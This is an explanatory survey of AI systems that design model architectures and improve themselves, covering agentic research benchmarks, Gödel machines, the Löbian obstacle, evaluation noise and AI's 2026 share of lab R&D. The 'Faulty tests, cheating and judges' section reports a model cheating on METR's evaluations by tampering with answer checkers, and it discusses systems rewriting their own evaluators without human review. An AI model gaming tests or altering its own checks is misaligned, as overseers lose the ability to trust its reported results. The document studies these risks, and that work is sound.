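Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, tried to encourage novelty by giving their system a research direction but no starting architecture. One line of designs improved from 18.91% to 94.11% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images. The best network passes information through a small set of learned vectors, and it also worked on two other image datasets. However, the system may still have drawn on existing knowledge. DeepMind's Perceiver had used a similar set of learned vectors in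 2021, and the system's novelty check compares a proposal only with its own earlier designs. Zoph and Le's 2016 network was more accurate on CIFAR-10, although Koo and colleagues were looking for small networks.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) traces where one agent's ideas came from. The agent raised a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 27 points, and 79.5% of the gain came from its first successful idea, adding the feed-forward layer that every standard transformer has. Its progress later stalled and resumed only after it received tools for searching the literature. The paper concludes that the agent selected and adapted published ideas rather than inventing new ones.

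*MLS-Bench* (2026) examines how well such improvements transfer, using 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. A method has to improve results generally, not just on one dataset. Leading agents could tune and recombine familiar parts, but they were far from reliably matching human-designed methods, even when given strong examples. They had trouble forming hypotheses and deciding how to use a limited number of experiments.

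Chip design shows a similar pattern, although "architecture" there means the organization of a computer. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ArchEval*, gave four agents 20 design problems, such as writing a rule for which data a processor should keep in its fast memory. With a ready-made simulator loop, all four matched or beat the existing designs. Without simulator feedback, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the Codex coding tool still beat them, with designs that performed 1.21 times as well on average. Even that agent's own performance predictions passed only 15% of the checks. The agents also discovered few useful new mechanisms, according to their work records. Each agent had only one run per problem, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Wang and colleagues regard such agents as useful assistants for optimization, not as independent architects.

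### Asking a model to reinvent something

Invention is easier to test in a system that has no access to the answer, because one can check whether it finds a known method independently. AutoML-Zero came close to such a test, since its evolutionary search found gradient descent with no literature to copy. Language models are harder to test this way because their training text includes nearly every famous method.

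*AInstein* (2025) tested whether models could solve research problems taken from published papers using only what they had learned in training. The best system succeeded on more than 70% of the problems, but its solution matched the published one at most 19% of the time. Human experts rated the models' solutions as more original than the published ones. These results don't show that the models invented anything, because a solution that differs from one paper can still appear in another.

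A cleaner approach is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such a model and checks for leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. If the model can recall an event from after 1913, later text probably got into its training data. Applying this method to recent inventions would require training a strong modern model from scratch without the relevant knowledge, which is very expensive.

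*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed a less demanding test: make an existing model forget a result, then ask it to derive the result again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* with 20 classic algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. To make a model forget an algorithm, they rewarded it for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. After this training, the models revealed no knowledge of the algorithm in 90% to 96% of checks.

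Next, each model received a programming problem that required an algorithm as fast as the forgotten one. It could run Python code, and after a failed attempt it received a diagnosis of the error written by the same model. A solution counted only if it passed every test within the time limit. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm and hint level. The table shows success rates for Google's Gemma-4-12B.

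| Forgotten algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest routes from one point in a network | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Bellman-Ford | Does the same when some links have negative lengths | 34.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Moore vote | Finds the majority item in a list in one pass | 0.0% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | Finds a phrase in a text without rechecking letters | 0.0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
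| Strassen | Multiplies tables of numbers with fewer multiplications | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were never found by any of the three models without hints. The models did better on algorithms with a simple structure or core idea. Gemma could usually program Strassen's method once someone had explained the steps, so the difficulty was in finding the idea. More feedback didn't solve this problem. One of the Qwen models raised its average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1% with diagnoses from a copy of itself, and to 36.6% with diagnoses from a stronger model, but it found 50% of the algorithms in all three cases.

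In another experiment, Zhao, Luo and colleagues did not change the weights and only prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models. Part of the apparent problem solving therefore seems to depend on recalling a name and the solution that goes with it.

Unlearning may distort the results by leaving traces of the algorithm behind, in which case the models are even worse at invention than they seem. It may also damage other abilities. After Gemma forgot one of the hardest algorithms, its score on the 2025 AIME dropped from 82.2% to 45.6%, so its failure on that problem is weak evidence about its ability to invent. But the Qwen model that forgot Strassen's method scored almost the same as before, 81.1% compared with 81.3%, and still never found the method without a step-by-step hint.

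The models were also small by 2026 standards, so the results may not apply to leading models. But the test was easier than real invention in one respect, because the problem stated how fast the solution had to be, and an inventor usually doesn't know that a faster method exists.

None of the 20 algorithms was a neural network. To run a comparable test for the transformer, researchers would take a capable model whose training text ends before June 2017, check that no later text leaked into its training data, and ask it to improve on the LSTM. Scoring the results wouldn't require large models, because in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues even very small modern transformers needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute.

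## How a system could tell that its successor is better

A new AlphaGo Zero network replaced the old one by beating it in a match. The weaker player doesn't need to understand the stronger one's moves, because the result shows which is better. But no game shows whether one system is more generally intelligent than another. If a new model writes a research plan that its predecessor could not have thought of, the predecessor may also be unable to tell whether the plan is good.

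Separate tests for separate skills only partly solve this. Yampolskiy points out that a change to a general-purpose program may improve it in one area and make it worse in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better overall. Someone has to decide how much each skill counts, and that decision can change the result. Suppose an old model scores 60 in programming and 80 in mathematics, and its proposed successor scores 70 and 74. If both subjects count equally, the successor wins by 72 to 70. If mathematics counts double, the old model wins by 73.3 to 72.7.

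Benchmark stitching puts many tests on one scale, and Genewein and colleagues consider it a sound basis for extrapolating progress. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, using models that were run on several of the same tests. A single number describes the models well only if models that do better on one test usually do better on the others. Errors in the tests also carry over into the scale.

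Chen and colleagues found that the evaluator was the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement they surveyed. They call an evaluator a verifier if it comes with a guarantee, as a proof checker does, and a judge if it is a trained or prompted model without one.

### Proof before every change

The most demanding evaluator accepts a new program only with a proof that it is better. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that works this way. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own starting code, what is known about its environment, and its utility, which is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that

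utility of switching now > utility of keeping the current program

The right side includes everything the current program might do later, such as finding an even better rewrite, so if the axioms are consistent, an accepted change is better than waiting for another one. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

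Schmidhuber preferred proof to testing because a machine with one life can't try out every candidate program. Fully testing how one program performs over a lifetime would take that whole lifetime, leaving no time to try a second.

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. In practice, search time is a more severe limit. The initial search gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of the time. With 50 possible instructions, a program of ten instructions might get a share of one in 50¹⁰. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the search could take about three billion years to produce it. The machine may replace this search with a faster one only after finding a proof that the replacement is better.

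Proofs can work for small systems. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 reachable positions, so a program could check every game the enlarged network, with its 585 adjustable numbers, could play and prove that it never loses. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because its behavior depends on billions of weights set by training, and its usefulness depends on people and events that no one has described in axioms. There is also no agreed formula for being better at research, so there is no precise statement to prove. A proof could still show that a faster routine inside the model gives the same outputs as the old one, but that covers only a small part of what a successor might change.

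Yampolskiy also considers it infeasible to search all possible programs for a provable improvement. He instead describes a system with enough scientific skill to build and test its replacement.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even a system with unlimited time for proofs would have trouble approving a successor like itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that keep its important properties, the way a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

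Suppose agent A acts only after proving from its axioms, T, that the action is safe. Its task is to build agent B, which will follow the same rule with the same axioms. A can't check all of B's future actions, since B is supposed to find actions that A would miss. A therefore needs a general guarantee that any action B proves safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out. T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. So A can establish the guarantee for a particular action only if its axioms already prove that the action is safe, and it gets no general reason to trust B. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle and traces it to the idea that trust between agents with shared axioms should come from proof.

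One way around this problem is to give A an extra axiom stating that T is reliable. A can then trust B, which uses only T, but B can't trust a successor that also uses T. With ten such axioms stacked, the chain can have ten successors, but each has weaker axioms than its maker, which is an odd basis for a chain of improving systems.

Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) by studying agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Their first result is about an agent that chooses its actions for all situations at once. If its success depends only on what it does, and not on how it works inside, then for every plan that includes rewriting itself there is an equally good plan that doesn't, so the agent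 has no reason to prefer a rewrite. But this agent fixes all its later actions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a successor that it can't predict.

Their second result is about an agent that chooses one action at a time, and such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that it will press red the other time, red is worth $3.50 on average and green $3, so it presses red. It would do better if it rewrote itself to plan both choices together. The proof that the agent won't want to rewrite itself depends on the assumption that such situations don't arise, which Demski and colleagues call unjustifiable. They try to replace it with more limited assumptions, and they present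 all their results as sketches. The theorems also cover only whether an agent would leave itself unchanged, not how it could recognize a better design.

Another proposal uses reflective oracles, which let agents form accurate beliefs about other agents like themselves. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that the oracles do this by letting a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. No real computer seems able to do that, and an agent that could foresee everything its successor would do wouldn't need to trust it. Demski has since turned to a model closer to the work of AI companies. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring program MATS, says he represents human scientific progress and AI progress as two separate learners and asks when one should trust the other.

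The Löbian obstacle doesn't block current systems, because they accept changes on the basis of tests. But because of the obstacle, there is not yet a safer mathematical method they could use instead.

### Small trials and large swings

Developers can't afford to train every candidate at full size, so they train small versions and assume that the best of these will also be the best at full size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu examined how well this works for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Changing only the random starting values or the order of the data could move accuracy by 2% to 4%, which is more than the 1% to 2% difference between architectures.

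Models of this size also lack some of the skills that a better architecture might improve. Allen-Zhu gave them the birth years of three people, told them that three others had the same birth years as the first three, and asked when the others were born. All the models guessed, so the test could not have identified a design that was better at reasoning in several steps. A low prediction error doesn't prove that a design is better either. Mamba and similar designs often reach a lower error early in training because they memorize quickly, but they do poorly on complex reasoning.

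His remedy is to train small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links, such as D→B, A→D and B→C, and has to say what comes two steps after A (here, B) without writing down the step in between. A program can generate unlimited examples and add steps until the model fails, which makes differences between designs much clearer.

These tests led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, which add a weighted sum of nearby tokens' internal representations to each token's own. He computed the sum with a convolution that spans four tokens and needs little extra computation. Canon layers increased the reasoning depth of transformers by 200% to 400% and let GLA, a form of linear attention, follow four links instead of one. In the same tests, Mamba2 fell to GLA's level without its built-in short convolution, so much of its advantage had come from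 that small component and not from the memory mechanism that sets it apart. Primer's evolutionary search had also added a short convolution to attention, but without an explanation of why it helped.

Some of these results held on real text at 1.3 billion parameters, where Canon layers brought GLA up to Mamba2's level. Early experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters gave consistent results. Allen-Zhu argues that the ability to follow several links at once matters even for a model that can write out its reasoning one link at a time, because the internal and written steps multiply. A model that takes four internal steps for each of eight written steps gets through 32.

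An improvement can also depend on the code or task that its inventors used. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a single codebase, using models of about 220 million parameters, and found that most brought no real improvement. This helps explain why the most widely used transformers had stayed so close to the original design despite years of proposed changes.

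*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters and reached the same conclusion. It also found that prediction error could be misleading for changes to the output of attention. For another kind of change, prediction error rose by 13% and test scores fell about as much as one would expect from that rise.

Human researchers had proposed these changes and believed in them enough to publish. An automated search produces far more candidates, which makes it easier to mistake a lucky result for an improvement.

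### The best of a thousand equal candidates

Suppose a system writes 1,000 new designs, and every one is as good as the current model. Each gets a single test score with a standard error of one point. Most scores will be within a point of the true value, but about one in 740 will be more than three points too high. The highest of the 1,000 scores will, on average, be 3.2 points above the true value.

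| Equally good candidates | Average apparent lead of the winner |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 points |

A fresh test of the winner would on average show no lead. If the system adopted the winner anyway, measured it again and wrote 1,000 more designs, the next round would also seem to gain three points. After ten rounds, the reported gains would add up to more than 30 points, although nothing had improved.

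Real candidates differ in quality, so selecting the top scorer does bring some improvement. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of half a point, and the scoring error is the same as before, the winner appears 3.6 points better than average but is really 0.7 points better. Its score therefore overstates the improvement about fivefold. The best design among the 1,000 is typically 1.6 points better than average, so the search finds less than half of the available improvement.

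ASI-ARCH faced this problem with its 1,773 designs. Its final lead over DeltaNet was 0.97 points, which is smaller than the swings Allen-Zhu describes for models with the same number of parameters. That comparison is a little harsh, because an average over 14 tests should vary less than a single test, but repeated training runs would have made the result much easier to trust.

### Faulty tests, cheating and judges

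Repeating a test reduces random error but can't correct a fault in the test itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose among its agents using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

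That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%, while a weaker model that had memorized the expected answers could score higher. A search guided by this benchmark would then select the weaker model. These faults cast little doubt on the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, but they matter when two strong systems differ by a few points. Newer benchmarks need checking too, and SWE-bench Pro was audited in 2026.

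A capable model may also find a way to pass a test without doing the task, for example by changing the program that checks its answer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

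It isn't obvious which scoring rule is right. Counting a cheated run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly, and leaving it out may remove mostly the hardest tasks. The upper figure is also doubtful because METR had warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even so, the scoring rule alone changed the result more than twentyfold, and an automated search would have to choose a rule before it could rank two such models.

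Using a language model as the judge can cause a similar problem. In ASI-ARCH, designs could rise in the ranking by fitting the judge's preferences without being better. If the judge is also the system's predecessor, it may not understand the successor's best ideas.

The risk increases when a system can change its own evaluator. Chen and colleagues regard a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review as the most consequential case in their survey. Schmidhuber's machine may change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one. *J-Zero*, which trains its Judge along with the solver, has no comparable safeguard.

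For recursive self-improvement, the evaluator also has to predict whether the successor will build good successors of its own. Wang and colleagues found that a coding agent's test score predicts this poorly, so they judged agents by their descendants.

### What better evaluation costs

The remedy that takes the least compute is to test the leading candidates again. In the example with 1,000 equal designs, testing the top 20 five more times adds only 100 runs. If the program then picks the winner using only the new scores, the false lead drops from 3.2 points to about 0.8. A final test of that one design removes the rest. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* recommends measuring this random variation first, by training the same design several times.

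Telling two good designs apart takes more work. If each design's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and the two designs' average scores differ by one point, researchers need about 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thirty-two runs are practical for tiny models but take a lot of compute at academic scale, which is why Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks are attractive.

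Held-out tests, which play no part in the selection, guard against designs that suit only the original tests. They worked well for ASI-ARCH, showing that its best design kept only a small part of its lead on new tests. But once developers use a held-out test to choose designs, it becomes part of the selection and no longer offers this protection. Publishing the questions lets later models train on them, while keeping them secret makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones. Either way, people have to keep writing new questions, and harder ones as the models improve.

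Researchers can retrain a design at several sizes to check whether its advantage holds in larger models. By a common estimate, the computation needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. One of ASI-ARCH's final runs, with 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens, therefore took about as much computation as 1,000 of its first small trials. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* tested only ten of its 20 changes at 3 billion parameters. Large runs take so much computation that researchers can check only a few winners this way, not the designs that the small trials discarded.

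Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to prefer a flattering number. METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than a single figure, although it doesn't settle how large the improvement is. Outside evaluators need access to the model and enough time to read what it did, since they can't detect cheating from a score alone.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, sets a higher standard in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, saying that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can test the result exhaustively in the real world. That is probably too strict for a faster routine, which a program can check in minutes. It is more reasonable for a successor meant to be better at everything, because some of its work, such as a medical treatment or a business plan, takes months or years to show results. According to a September 2026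 paper on self-improving AI, covered in the same article, the process stops being worthwhile if developing and testing each new model costs more than the improvement is worth.

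## How much of building a new model AI does in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at one leading laboratory, while people still chose what to work on. The table divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into seven steps, with the tic-tac-toe player as a small example. AI does far more of the work in some steps than in others.

| Step | What someone has to do | In the tic-tac-toe player |
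| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a direction | Decide which problem is worth the effort | Aim for a stronger player or for one that handles larger boards |
| Design | Propose an architecture, a learning rule or another change | Add a second middle layer |
| Data | Collect, write and clean the training material | Generate games by self-play |
| Training code | Write the program that trains the network and make it fast | Write the file that updates the 585 numbers |
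| Large runs | Train at full size and keep the chips working | Leave the laptop running overnight |
| Post-training | Train the network further for particular uses | Practice against opponents that start in a corner |
| Evaluation | Decide whether the result is better | Play a match against the old network |

### Writing code and making it faster

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% may be slightly too low because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the remaining code wasn't typed by people either. It counts only code that reaches production; Anthropic's leaders have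 put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

However, counting lines treats every line as equally important. In a 200-line file that trains the tic-tac-toe network, one line might set the number of layers. If a person wrote that line and Claude wrote the other 199, Claude's share would be 99.5%, even though the person designed the network. The 80% figure therefore shows that Claude has changed most of the software around Anthropic's models, but it doesn't show how many of the ideas came from Claude.

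Anthropic also gives each new model the same test of speeding up training code. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against reading the number as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. The comparison between models is more informative. Claude changed only the training code, and people had set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

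AI speeds up code less when engineers have already optimized it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. One program it improved was a kernel (a small routine that runs directly on the chip) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size. Google DeepMind reported that this made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

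Those figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention by up to 32.5%. A faster kernel does the same calculation, so neither change altered the architecture or what the model could learn from a given amount of text. The changes did let one generation of Gemini help train the next. Business Standard notes that people still define AlphaEvolve's problems and decide how to evaluate the answers.

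OpenAI's researchers also delegate a lot of work to AI agents. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organization. Before June, the agents had worked fewer days in total than the humans. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices outside customers pay. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a hopeless approach count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious bug.

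### Keeping runs going and training further

Large training runs can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's design. At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

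Agents at OpenAI now do more monitoring of training runs and more troubleshooting. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. In this work, the agents change settings and supporting software, and the main benefit is that researchers wait less.

People still decide whether to start a very large training run. At OpenAI, they also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that frontier models are becoming more complex and that people still have to manage this complexity, in ways that are hard to automate. Business Standard adds that training a top model costs billions of dollars, a budget no organization will hand to an AI system.

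Smaller training runs are cheap enough to hand over to an AI system. Live Science describes a 2026 experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training had to improve a 30-billion-parameter language model. It tried different training techniques and used the results to change its approach to later experiments. Over four rounds, the model's benchmark scores rose modestly. The system changed the training recipe, which in turn changed the model's weights. Adjusting its approach between rounds is a small step toward improving how it improves models, but four rounds are too few to tell whether the adjustments made later rounds more productive.

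### Research on a question that someone else chose

Agents can also carry out a research project from start to finish once people have set the question. In April 2026, Anthropic published a test on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was what the weak supervisor achieved alone, and the highest was what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. The measure was the share of this gap that a method recovered:

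(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores in roughly a week. Agents running on Claude recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computation. If the lowest score were 60% and the highest 80%, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They changed how the strong model learns from the weak one's answers.

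This is the strongest result for AI-led research that Anthropic has described, but the agents had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the methods did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases. Agents are much better suited to problems that a program can score, since they can try many ideas and keep whatever works.

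Choosing the next step without such a score is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unproductive direction. Claude received the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the person's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

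Those moments favored the model because Anthropic had selected ones where the person made a mistake. In another 127 moments, where the person's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between these two kinds, a model with rates of 64% and 20% would make the better suggestion 42% of the time. It could still be useful to someone who can tell which of its suggestions are good.

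OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research phase, using a list from the research organization Epoch AI that starts with deciding what to do, continues through design, building, running and analysis, and ends with communication. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. This measure somewhat understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for a new one may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

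Outside the companies, agents have produced complete research papers. The AI Scientist, from a group at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own papers. Its reviews are weaker evidence than those of outside experts, because a system reviewing its own work may repeat its original mistakes.

### What "leads" and "intern" mean

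In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company's index rates tasks on a scale of automation levels (AL) devised by Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, at AL0 AI has no part in the work. At AL3 it does large chunks under close human direction, at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works with no person involved.

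For the tic-tac-toe player, a programmer at AL3 might ask for a second layer, check it, and then ask for a test match. At AL4, the programmer would ask for a stronger player and supervise while the AI decided how to build one. At AL5, the AI would notice by itself that the player kept losing from a certain opening, then design, test and install a better version. "Leads" means AL4. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

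Anthropic used its own models to rate its work. The ratings were based on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and says the field has no standard method, Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The line between close direction and supervision is also easy to misjudge. At least 64% of the work was rated AL3. If the models had mistakenly rated one in ten AL3 tasks one level too high, about seven of the 26 percentage points would be errors.

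Mistakes of that size are too small to explain the rise since February, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way. But the 26% is a share of all research and development work, from repairing a crashed training job to designing a new form of attention, so it doesn't show which parts of the system Claude changed.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction and can handle some jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. Over the preceding six months, however, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if 70 of 100 such tasks succeeded, fewer than 35 would have succeeded without help.

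An intervention may be as small as correcting a file name. The figures also end in July, so the newest models may need less help. Even so, many of these agents were far from working alone for days. OpenAI used another AI classifier to measure success. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may have removed some of the most open-ended research.

METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on November 5, 2026. It concluded that people remain in control and that AI contributes mostly as a research assistant (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and found that the company's models were improving faster than a year earlier. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, one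 of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

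### Architectures that outsiders can't inspect

Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether an AI system designed any part of a current frontier model's architecture, and closed laboratories rarely disclose their architectures. Anthropic says that all current frontier models use the transformer, but transformers can differ in attention, memory and the connections between layers, so one of these models could include a layer like ASI-ARCH's.

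Companies that release a model's weights also have to reveal its architecture, since nobody could run the model without it. But the released files don't show whether a person or a program proposed each part of the design.

Even an outside reviewer with access can't settle the matter publicly when readers can see its main conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. This is a reasonable safety argument, but the redactions also serve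 Anthropic's commercial interests.

Chen and colleagues note the same problem for research on self-improvement as a whole. The laboratories have the most advanced systems, and outsiders see only what those laboratories choose to publish. The lack of published reports of AI-made architectures is therefore weak evidence that none exist. Nor does a high share of AI-written code show that Claude or GPT has begun to redesign itself.

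*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that could narrow this gap. Existing data comes mostly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much of the real work AI does. One proposed measure is the capital share of research spending. If a company spent more on computation and less on researchers over time for the same kind of work, that would suggest that machines were replacing labor, and the company could publish the figure without disclosing its model's design. The figure would not show whether people or AI designed the architecture, though, and it could also rise because chips became more expensive.

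### How close the closed loop is

A September 2026 preprint on "the last AI built by humans" offers a five-level scale for judging such systems. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which attributes the scale to Duan and colleagues, the levels range from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement itself. In between, a system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides what to do about them. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own system, which builds up reusable skills for robots, at the first three levels and does not claim to reach the fifth.

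Much of the work counted in the companies' figures belongs near the bottom of this scale, because a person sets the task and AI carries it out. Claude's project on weak supervisors ranks higher because the agents decided what to try. A-Evolve-Training changed its approach between rounds, which resembles the fifth level in a very limited form. A system can therefore do a little of the highest level's work while remaining poor at the levels below, so a single level doesn't describe it well. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, and that there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

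Several companies are working toward the top level. Jeff Clune's Recursive Superintelligence aims at self-improving AI in general. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by the people who led DeepMind's chip-design system AlphaChip, concentrates on hardware. It wants to cut chip design time from one or two years to days, and later to train better AI models on AI-designed chips. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk has said that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before it, though not yet automatically, and that full automation might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027.

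Clune considers self-improving AI inevitable, but his essay on why he works on it gives no date. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) quotes an unnamed researcher telling IEEE Spectrum that truly self-improving systems are "right around the corner". Founders of companies that aim to build such systems have an obvious reason to expect them, and an argument that these systems will eventually exist is little help in judging how soon.

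Peter Bentley told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to expect an AI to start generating better and better AIs by itself. He points out that computers have improved themselves through evolutionary search and reinforcement learning for decades without doing the research needed to create a more powerful successor. He adds that recursive self-improvement would require exhaustive testing and a system that can enhance its own training and hardware. His first point fits AlphaGo Zero and the early architecture searches, but agents that design their own experiments have gone further in narrow projects. His hardware requirement seems too strict, because a better learning rule could produce a better successor on the same chips. But he is right that such a system would still depend on people for power and chips.

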